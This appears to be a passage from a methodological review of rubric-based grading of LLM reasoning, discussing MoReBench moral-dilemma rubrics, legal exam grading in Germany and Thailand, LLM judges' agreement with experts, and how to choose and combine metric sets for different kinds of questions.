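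Even the corrected score deducts too little for serious faults. An otherwise perfect answer that recommends leaving Alex behind gets 94 out of 100, although the instructions reserve a weight of −3 for errors that make an answer actively harmful or invalidate its reasoning.

### Good arguments for opposite conclusions

A rubric for a question with several defensible answers should not favour one of them. Chiu and colleagues tested for this bias on 30 dilemmas. Six experts wrote a weak, a medium and a strong argument for a randomly assigned conclusion to each dilemma, and five other experts wrote a strong argument for the opposite conclusion. The scores distinguished the weak, medium and strong arguments. The two sets of strong arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.56).

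The two groups' similar average scores are weaker evidence of neutrality than they seem. Even if every rubric gave a large bonus to one of the two conclusions, the averages would come out nearly equal. Because the conclusions were assigned at random, the first group would have argued for the favoured side in about half of the dilemmas, and the second group in the rest.

A better test would compare the absolute difference in score between the two strong arguments for each dilemma with the typical difference between two strong arguments for the same conclusion. If the first difference is larger, the rubrics favor one conclusion over the other.

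Some of the rubrics may favor one answer by design. Under the instructions, a criterion can require a definite answer, and this is expected to be more common when the AI system itself has to act. That is reasonable if only one action is defensible, but the dilemma then tests something closer to final correctness.

### What models can list and what they write

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underestimates the models because its experts had to list everything a good answer should contain, while the models only had to give their reasoning and a decision. They had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, using the experts' instructions. The benchmark's judge then checked how much of each human rubric appeared in the model's rubric.

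| Model | Human content in the model's list | Score of its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models can evidently produce many considerations that they leave out of an ordinary answer. This isn't always a failing, since the three considerations that decide the matter may help someone asking for advice more than all 23 would. Anyone grading for completeness has to request it in the prompt.

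The small models' results suggest that the listing test is easy. Llama 3.1 8B, an old and weak model, produced a list that covered more of the human content than one by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Broad items such as "weighs competing values" probably match something in almost any rubric. Checking a model's list against the rubric for a different dilemma would show how much credit such items earn. The ordinary answers separated the models much better, with a gap of about 10 points between the weakest large model and the best small one.

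Naming a consideration also takes less skill than using it. Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into identifying the relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending an action that fits the result. A list of considerations is evidence that a model can do the first two steps, but not that it would do them without being asked or weigh the considerations sensibly.

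Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that appeared in only one of the two rubrics. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, 5,748 points appeared only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 only in the humans', a ratio of 2.26. They chose dilemmas where the human rubrics seemed to have the most unique content, so the ratio might be higher on the full set.

Most of the models' surplus of unique points concerns how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion, framing the dilemma fairly or admitting uncertainty. The ratio falls to about 1.4 without the categories for practical wisdom and epistemic humility. The human rubrics had slightly more unique points than the models' on consequences, harm and benefit (917 against 878). GPT-5.4 had by far the highest ratio, at 4.44, but it also judged which points were unique, so self-preference may have contributed.

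### Rewriting the human criteria

The benchmark's instructions require criteria that most good answers would meet, whichever line of argument they take. One criterion in the expedition rubric breaks this rule by giving 2 points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, a detail that a good argument for either choice could omit.

Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas and rewrite those that were too specific. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Together, they changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini were also among the models tested, but their gains were close to the average, so there is no sign that they rewrote the criteria in their own favour.

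More than half of the marks the models had lost therefore depended on how the experts worded the criteria. This is good evidence against treating the original scores as a measure of how much moral reasoning the models lack, but weaker evidence that the models reason well, because broader criteria are easier to meet. For example, to meet a criterion about the possible loss of a treatment for hypoxia, an answer has to explain why the research matters. If the criterion were rewritten to cover only "the value of the research", a passing mention would be enough.

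Under the rewritten criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, less than 3 points below the best model. Either this kind of moral analysis requires little capability, or the new criteria no longer distinguish good answers from mediocre ones. Testing the criteria on the weak, medium and strong arguments that experts wrote for MoReBench could help settle this. If the criteria still separate the three levels, the rewrite removed needless detail; otherwise, it removed part of the standard for a good answer.

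A further experiment found the same pattern without any rewriting. Zhu and Lazar paired 5,181 human criteria with model-written criteria that made the same or a similar point, then applied both to the same answers. The answers met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the model-written ones. The human criteria often added conditions, such as requiring an answer to identify a consideration *and* explain how it affects the argument. Some of these conditions result from clumsy drafting, but explaining how a consideration affects the argument is part of weighing it rather than just mentioning it.

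Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that without human answers, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is good or bad. The experts' strong arguments offer a partial comparison. They averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is about 77 out of 100 if the scores use the formula's scale from −1 to 1, or about 54 if they use a scale from 0 to 1. Either way, the experts also fell far short of full marks, which supports the view that the rubrics demand more than a good answer of ordinary length contains.

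### Defensible solutions in law

Legal examiners have dealt with this problem for much longer. In Germany, an examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate justifies it consistently and with weighty reasons. Nagl traces this rule to two 1991 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court. Examiners can still give a defensible solution with a thin argument fewer points than a better solution.

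A rubric's scoring has to allow for this. Nagl gives an example in which the answer to one question determines whether a second question arises. Suppose the first, worth 4 points, is whether a contract exists, and the second, worth 6, is what the buyer owes under it. A candidate who defensibly concludes that there is no contract never reaches the second question. Marking the answer out of 10 penalises a legally sound solution, but marking it out of 4 gives full marks for less work. The examiner has to decide in advance how to make the points available on both routes comparable. If a candidate takes a route that nobody foresaw, a person should grade it.

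The rule on errors carried forward applies instead to a candidate who *wrongly* denies the contract, so the rubric has to record why a step is missing.

*BenGER* grades German case solutions on ten criteria:

- correctness of the result
- identification of the issues
- legal basis
- knowledge of legal doctrine
- application of the law to the facts
- depth on the main problems
- legal method
- organisation
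- terminology
- formal correctness

The first seven criteria carry 90 of the 100 points. They largely follow the German style of legal opinion, in which the writer states the rule to be examined, defines its elements, applies each element to the facts and only then concludes. A fluent solution can still lose marks for failing to connect a rule to the facts. Separate criteria also reveal the occasional solution that applies the law soundly but states the wrong result, or reaches the right result by misapplying the law.

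On the 45 solutions that people also graded, the kappa between the judge's pass-or-fail decisions and the humans' was 0.60. The judge's scores differed from the mean of three graders by 10.8 points on average. The graders also differed a great deal from each other, and their highest and lowest scores for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average.

The judge disagreed with the graders mostly on presentation and on results reached by a different route from the reference solution's. The German rule protects answers that take a different route, but the paper's discussion doesn't include a count of them. A criterion called "correctness of the result" is risky here because a judge that treats the reference result as the only possible one can penalise a defensible alternative.

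The judge was also less reliable on solutions written by models, where its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with human scores, compared with 0.76 on human-written solutions. It passed Calderon and colleagues' test for replacing a human grader on the human-written solutions but failed it on the model-written ones. Only 15 of the solutions were model-written, but all six judges the researchers tried did worse on them.

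According to Nagl's October 2026 review, nobody had yet tested an automatic legal grader with deliberately constructed alternative solutions. Nagl proposes a simple version of such a test. An examiner takes a good answer and writes a variant that defends a different result equally well. The grader should give the variant as much credit as the original, and it should lower the score of either version when the decisive reason is removed.

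### When the judges side with the majority

Experts can also disagree about how good a particular answer is. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. All of them used the official grading regulation and a model solution.

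The regulation combines the correctness of the final answer with the quality of the reasoning. A right answer with unusable reasoning gets 0 to 1 out of 10, a wrong answer with good reasoning gets 2 to 4, and a right answer with good reasoning gets 7 to 8. The regulation doesn't specify how to grade an answer that reaches the right conclusion but leaves out the provision that decides the case. Three answers did this, relying on a general rule about company directors without naming the exception for people who act in good faith.

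| Grader | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Examiner A treated the missing provision as fatal, as a mathematics teacher might refuse credit for a right answer without the step that justifies it. The other examiners considered the reasoning good enough. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all mentioned the missing provision in their explanations but still gave middling or good marks.

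Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged at least 5 on these answers, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues count as in or near the majority's range of 6 to 8. Sixteen of the 22 were inside that range. Three other judges averaged between 4.5 and 4.8. No judge consistently reproduced the minority reading. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to Examiner A, averaging 2.3, but it was strict on only two of the three answers.

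This evidence rests on three answers to one question and one dissenting examiner. The strict reading may also be rare among Thai examiners, which would make it less surprising that none of the 26 judges applied it. The judges' judgments are also not independent, since models tend to share errors.

The study does show a problem with the usual method of choosing the judge that agrees most with the average human score. The three examiners' scores on the disputed answers averaged about 5.1. A judge that gives these answers a 6 is much closer to that average than a strict judge that agrees with Examiner A, so this method will discard the strict judge. High agreement among the remaining judges can then hide the examiners' dispute. Across all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro but only 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three disputed answers, it was 0.79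 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners.

The best remedy is to settle the point in the rubric, if someone has the authority to do so. Otherwise, Nagl recommends accepting a set of defensible grades during validation instead of requiring the experts to choose one, and cites work in which judges chosen for their agreement with single forced labels performed up to 31% worse.

### Whose morality the rubric contains

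Any rubric for moral reasoning reflects its authors' values, because they decide which considerations count, how much each is worth and which faults are unforgivable. A critic could argue that MoReBench measures how closely a model's reasoning resembles that of a particular group of philosophers. Its experts were mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada (83%) and mostly men (74%), and none came from Africa or the Middle East.

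The expedition rubric partly supports the critic. It deducts 3 points for a categorical claim that one option is universally correct, so someone who believes that a leader must never gamble with a climber's life could lose marks for saying so plainly. It also gives 2 points for recognising that pushing on might show more respect for a colleague who is speaking on Alex's behalf, but a strict utilitarian would care about such respect only for its effects on welfare. The general ban on illegal advice is contestable too, since some people defend breaking an unjust law.

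Chiu and colleagues tried to limit this influence. They told the experts not to rely on any moral theory, and told reviewers to remove criteria that assume claims a substantial share of moral philosophers reject. This probably removes the most partisan criteria. But it uses professional philosophers' views to decide what is controversial, and a view that is common elsewhere may have few defenders among philosophers.

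Another reply is to name the theory used for grading. A companion set of 150 cases grades answers by the standards of five theories, and the model receives a definition of the one it must use. The score then measures whether the model can reason as, for example, a utilitarian would, which people who reject utilitarianism can also assess. Models averaged 65.9 on Kantian ethics and 64.8 on utilitarianism, compared with 58.0 on virtue ethics and 56.7 on a theory that derives morality from bargains among self-interested people. Each theory has its own cases and criteria, so some of these differences may reflect harder rubrics. The method also doesn't settle which theory a model should use when someone asks for advice without naming one.

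Zhu and Lazar suggest that models could write more consistent and pluralistic rubrics under human supervision. Their results show that this would introduce different values rather than remove values from the rubrics. The models' extra criteria leaned heavily towards balance, caution and practical steps, which is a recognisable moral style. If similar models also applied the rubric, they would probably miss the same things.

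The most persuasive argument for written rubrics is that a judge asked to rate moral reasoning out of 10 without one still applies values from its training, and nobody can inspect them. People can at least challenge a written criterion. Nagl defends rubrics in law partly for this reason, but a law examiner also has recognised authority to set the standard, and candidates can contest the result. No one has comparable authority over morality, so publishing a moral rubric lets people see its values but doesn't make those values legitimate.

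Researchers can measure how much the rubric writers' values affect the scores. Groups from different moral traditions could independently write rubrics for the same dilemmas, and a judge could grade the same answers with each rubric. If the ranking of the models stays the same, the writers' values matter little for that comparison. If it changes, reporting a separate result for each rubric would be more informative than reporting an average.

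## Choosing a metric set for each kind of question and combining the scores

Leaving out one vital step can ruin a set of instructions, while an argument about a hospital's duties can survive the loss of one consideration. This suggests grading the two with different metric sets, meaning different criteria, weights and rules for combining the scores. The argument for doing so is that a criterion's meaning, its importance and a judge's reliability in applying it can all change with the kind of question.

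### Evidence for each premise

The meaning of "valid" varies with the kind of question. Lee and Hockenmaier found that researchers working on factual and common-sense questions usually call a step valid if it follows from earlier steps, while those working on mathematics and logic usually require it to be correct. Neither definition suits instructions. "Sift the flour" is not true or false, and it doesn't follow logically from "measure the flour". On a normative question, such as whether to give a patient bad news, the patient's right to know and the distress the news would cause don't entail a decision, because someone still has to weigh them.

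The evidence that criteria change in importance from question to question is mostly examples, such as the one about cake flour without cornstarch. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, applies criteria such as age-appropriateness to every task but allows their value to vary with the context. This design choice is a judgment and doesn't show that different weights make scores more accurate.

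Reliability has the most direct evidence. Goel and colleagues compared judges with experts choosing between two research plans. The judges and experts agreed 78% to 84% of the time on which plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on clear execution. Rao and Callison-Burch tested a judge on 100 chats and found that it matched the reference labels for factual accuracy in 87% of them, and those for helpfulness, naturalness and two similar qualities in 38% to 58%. Part of that gap is because accuracy was a yes-or-no question, while the others had several levels. On those, the judge was within one level of the reference label 85% to 93% of the time.

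People also agree less with each other on open-ended tasks. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found the highest agreement, both among people and between people and the judge, on the one task with an external target. Judge error therefore doesn't explain all of the lower agreement between people and the judge on the other tasks.

If a model grades a criterion unreliably, it may be better to change how the criterion is checked than to replace it. In *RubricEval* (2026), GPT-4o correctly judged only 61.3% of criteria about order or sequence. Order still matters in a recipe, but a program should check it where possible.

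### Comparisons with a uniform set

No published study seems to have compared a uniform metric set with tailored ones on both procedural and normative questions while keeping everything else the same. The evidence for tailoring metrics to the kind of question is therefore indirect.

Lail and Markham (2026) ran the closest test in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. Their judges scored four responses to each of 1,753 questions and had to give the best one the highest score, with ties counting as errors. For each of five question categories, including factuality, mathematics and safety, the researchers wrote one sentence in advance and added it to the general prompt. For mathematics, they asked the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. The table gives accuracy without and with the added sentence.

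| Judge | All questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one run | 71.7% → 74.7% | 61.2% → 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one run | 72.3% → 74.1% | 75.3% → 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4, average of eight runs | 81.5% → 83.6% | 74.9% → 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, average of eight runs | 82.7% → 83.4% | 89.0% → 75.3% |

The overall gains are small but consistent. Lail and Markham's conclusion that they carry over between providers holds for the totals and for factuality and safety, where both judges improved with one run and with eight. It does not hold for mathematics, where the same sentence helped GPT-5.4 and hurt Claude. Claude's loss of almost 14 points over eight runs is too large to dismiss as noise.

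Most of GPT-5.4's gain in a single run seems to have come from breaking ties. The share of tied questions fell from 20.4% to 17.4%, matching the 3-point rise in accuracy. If these were ties for first place, the judge scored a wrong response above all others on 7.9% of questions both before and after. The study lacks a control in which the judge receives the sentence for a different category, so any extra sentence about quality might have helped.

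*AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) compared rubrics for grading AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. Scores from a fixed generic rubric had a correlation of 0.51 with human rankings, compared with 0.65 for a domain template and 0.72 for a rubric that a model generated for the task. But the generic rubric was a weak baseline, since GPT-4o reached 0.64 with no rubric. GPT-4o reached 0.68 when it scored each step for helpfulness, fluency and safety, using as many calls as the generated-rubric method. The generated rubric improved on that 0.68 by 0.04, or by 0.11 with the system's other features.

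*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions into evidence reasoning, decision support, high-risk tasks and creative tasks, and gives each type its own scoring rule. The rule for decision support, for example, gives five times the weight to whether the advice can be acted on. On financial research, the tailored rules agreed with the human ranking of systems no better than a uniform pass-or-fail rule did, as both had a correlation of 0.8833 with it.

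*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) built lists of about 250 reasoning errors for each domain. Using these lists as a rubric made a judge somewhat better at classifying traces, but the baseline judge had no rubric and also worked in one stage instead of two.

A careless rubric can make grading less accurate. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, by Chen and colleagues, cites a test in which naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. The task is to choose between two answers, so random guessing would average 50%.

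### FLASK's skills for each question

*FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of choosing metrics for each question. It defined 12 skills, including logical correctness, factuality, completeness and harmlessness. For each of 1,740 questions, a model picked the three most important skills, and a judge scored the answer from 1 to 5 on each, using a rubric for that skill.

On 200 questions, GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.680 with human scores when it graded several skills separately, compared with 0.641 when it gave a single overall score. Two other judges showed similar gains. The gains could come from grading skills separately, from choosing the skills to suit each question, or both. Scoring the same three skills on every question would have separated these effects.

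The reference answer mattered more than the skills. Removing it lowered the correlation from 0.680 to 0.516, while removing the descriptions of each score level lowered it only to 0.646. A grader with limited time should probably obtain good references before refining the criteria.

### A metric set for each kind of question

The following sets are a reasonable starting point, given how each kind of answer fails.

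| Question | Reference | Criteria | Combining rule | Check in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The final answer, with a worked solution if the steps count | Final correctness, validity, relevance | Separate marks for answer and method, carrying errors forward in the method mark | Equivalence of answers, arithmetic, units |
| Multi-step factual | The answer and the source documents | Final correctness, groundedness, whether each step follows | Fail if the conclusion depends on an unsupported claim, otherwise a weighted sum | Matching of short answers, whether names, numbers and quotations occur in the sources |
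| Procedural | A working procedure, its vital steps and which steps depend on others | Vital steps, quantities, required order, clarity | Fail on any critical failure, then score the rest | Order, counts, allowed ranges, tool logs |
| Normative | Settled facts, relevant norms and several defensible conclusions | Considerations, facts tied to norms, weighing, a conclusion that fits | Fail on seriously harmful advice, then a weighted sum with a profile | Whether cited rules and quotations exist |

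Some cells have stronger evidence behind them than others. Studies of mathematics, medicine and law directly support giving the judge a reference. The rules for combining scores are based mainly on what the answer is for, and nobody seems to have tested these four metric sets against one another.

### Two rankings that come out backwards

Suppose a judge scores every answer from 0 to 5 for correctness, relevance and coherence, and the grader averages the three scores.

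| Question | Answer | Correctness | Relevance | Coherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the hospital disclose a harmless error? | A: disclose it, with a rambling argument | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Should the hospital disclose a harmless error? | B: report it internally, with a careful argument | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3.33 |
| How do you make cake flour? | C: polished instructions without cornstarch | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.67 |
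| How do you make cake flour? | D: complete but slightly untidy instructions | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |

A beats B only because the reference recommends disclosure and the judge counts any other verdict as wrong. If any defensible conclusion counts as correct, B also gets a 5 for correctness and wins 5 to 3.67.

Lowering the weight of correctness could also reverse the result. If correctness has weight w and the other two criteria share the rest equally, A scores 3 + 2w and B scores 5 − 5w. A is ahead only if w is more than 2/7 (about 0.29), so changing the weight from a third to a quarter puts B first. Redefining correctness is the better fix, because lowering its weight would also help a well-written answer that tells the nurse to delete the record.

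In the cake flour example, C beats D under any positive weights because it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on two. Requiring a minimum score on each criterion doesn't help either, because each answer's lowest score is 4. The judge gave C a 4 for correctness because most of its steps were right, and no criterion covers whether the answer includes the vital steps. A separate check for critical failures would fail C regardless of its average score.

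### Averages, weighted sums, minimums and profiles

According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), most existing rubric judges give every criterion the same weight. Equal weighting is still a choice about what matters. In a rubric with three criteria, for example, splitting coherence into "order" and "clarity" raises its share of the average from a third to half.

A weighted sum makes the choice visible, but strong scores can still hide a serious weakness. Ding gives the example of an agent that scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning. Its overall score is 3.8, which implies a weight of 0.3 for reasoning, and it passes a threshold of 3.5. Raising the threshold to 3.9 would reject this agent, although Ding argues that no overall threshold can prevent the problem. But that threshold would also reject an agent with scores of 4, 4 and 3, which has no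 serious weakness. Requiring at least 3 for reasoning would reject only the first agent.

Penalties are a softer alternative, but a single penalty may barely lower the total, as in MoReBench. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen and colleagues score a critical violation on a high-risk task as −0.5, so an answer that meets the other nine of ten equally weighted criteria still averages 0.85.

Required minimums are sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each of five criteria, and its errors are independent, it will reject 23% of good answers overall. Graders should therefore use required minimums only for serious faults that a program or a well-tested judge can detect.

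A rubric without any rule for trade-offs may not determine a winner at all. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, illustrate this with two replies to a question about reaching a campus. One names two travel options and their cost, and the other is brief and picks a single option. Each passes two of four criteria. One set of weights gives the first reply 0.70 and the second 0.30, and another set reverses the scores. Pan and colleagues propose declaring a winner only if every weighting the rubric allows gives the same result:

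w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > 0 for every allowed set of weights w

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the first answer's leads on criteria 1, 2 and 3. For A against B, the leads are +5, −2 and −2, so the winner depends on the weights.

Judges often pick a winner even when told not to. Pan and colleagues told six open models exactly which response won each criterion, and instructed them to withhold a verdict if each response won at least one. The models still chose a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same response after the two swapped places, and it always chose the one that won more criteria, although the prompt prohibited majority rule. For the hospital question, majority rule would pick B, while the average would pick the other response.

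Models that could reason before judging broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1 Sol read real responses without a stated rule, it picked a winner without stating its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

Withholding a verdict also has a drawback. On essays, *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) attributes lower agreement between judges and people to a rule that ranks one answer above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion. However, the difference was less than 0.01 in two of the three comparisons the paper cites. On another set of human ratings, Pan and colleagues settled an additional 2.5% of comparisons by setting partial limits on the weights. These new verdicts disagreed with people's overall preferences 3.9% of the time, compared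 with 0.9% for verdicts that needed no trade-off.

Reporting each score separately avoids having to combine them, and it suits a developer who wants to know what to fix. It doesn't produce a ranking or a training reward, so anyone who needs either must still specify a rule for combining the scores.

### Mixed questions and wrong labels

Many questions mix kinds, such as whether the hospital should disclose the error and how staff should tell the patient. A grader can score the normative and procedural parts separately and report both results. It shouldn't average them, because excellent instructions for an indefensible plan have no value. As in Nagl's contract example, an answer that defensibly recommends against disclosure shouldn't lose marks for omitting the procedural part.

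In *EvolMem*, a test of models' memory across conversations, Shen and colleagues use exact matching for results, step order for processes and a judge with weighted criteria for open-ended answers. They combine two of these methods for five of the seven abilities they test. When a model has to reproduce a procedure, a judge grades the content and a program scores the order, because the researchers found that the judge could not fully determine whether the order was right. They did not compare this arrangement with a uniform set of metrics, so it shows that splitting the grading is practical but not that it is more accurate.

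Tailoring metrics to each question also requires a person or model to label the questions. In FLASK, people accepted 95% of a model's choices of skills but only 81% of its choices of subject area. In *SEAR* (2026), a system for directing requests to models, a small model was 72% accurate at filling in categories that describe each request.

The damage from wrong labels depends on how much the wrong metric set hurts. Suppose the right set raises agreement with experts by g points, the wrong one lowers it by h points, and a share e of the labels is wrong. Tailoring helps overall if

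(1 − e) × g > e × h

If 5% of question labels are wrong, choosing a metric set by label helps on average as long as the wrong set does less than 19 times as much harm as the right set does good. If 28% are wrong, that limit falls to about 2.6 times.

Chen and colleagues deliberately changed some of *CalibratedRubric*'s type labels. The gap between the best and worst systems stayed at 94.9 points with 10% of labels wrong, but fell to 87.0 with 20% and 84.0 with 30%. They treat this as evidence that task types matter. It shows that the labels affect the scores, but a wider gap isn't necessarily more accurate. Their method sensibly falls back on a uniform rule when the classifier is unsure. Another precaution is to label the question before any answers arrive, so that an answer can't influence which criteria apply to it.

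### Comparability, flattering metrics and cost

With separate metric sets, a 4 for instructions and a 4 for a moral argument don't measure the same thing. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks, divides the points an answer earns by the points available for that task, then averages the results so that every task counts equally. The scores then share a range but still differ in meaning. In EvolMem, for example, models averaged 72% on retrieving facts and 29% on keeping to a user's earlier instructions. For the second ability, a judge's score counts as a pass only if it reaches 0.8, so part of the difference may come from the cut-off.

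Comparing systems within each category is safer than comparing them across categories. Even uniform criteria don't guarantee comparable scores, because judges apply them with different reliability and the judges' own rankings change between benchmarks. A shared core of criteria can support a limited comparison across categories, as in *L2-Bench*, which has universal criteria as well as criteria for each teaching skill and for individual tasks. For reasoning traces, the core could check whether the response agrees with the facts in the question, reaches a conclusion that fits its argument and avoids seriously harmful advice.

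A developer who is free to choose metrics can also choose the ones that make its model look best. In the hospital example, moving one weight from a third to a quarter changes the winner. Developers can prevent this by fixing the categories, criteria, weights and combining rule before seeing any results. Lail and Markham did this with their five sentences, storing them in their code repository before collecting data. Publishing the scores for each criterion also lets others try different weights.

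The extra cost can be small if the criteria are written for a kind of question rather than for each question. Lail and Markham's added sentence raised the cost of grading by roughly a tenth. Ding reports that generating one rubric for each type of task and reusing it cuts the cost by more than 95%. Ye and colleagues limited question-specific checklists to their 89 hardest questions because each checklist needed manual review, but the checklists did make the judge's scores more stable when a model padded an answer.

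Validation takes more work, because the judge has to be tested within each category. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, an automatic grader had an overall F1 score of 0.669, measured against another model's labels. The score was 0.762 on responses that simple rules could handle and 0.545 on those sent to a model judge. The judge received the harder responses, so the gap doesn't show that it was worse than the rules. But someone who saw only the overall score would overestimate the judge's performance on the responses it graded.

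The test also has to cover the scores on each criterion. Pan and colleagues used a fixed rule to combine people's scores on separate criteria, then compared the result with each person's overall preference. The result differed from the preference in 0.6% of cases when the scores came from the same person, and in 28.8% when they were the average of other people's scores. The rule was the same both times, so even a perfect rule can't make up for criterion scores that the intended expert would not have given. Calderon and colleagues suggest testing a judge on 50 to 100 expert-graded answers, so testing it on each of four categories would need 200 to 400.
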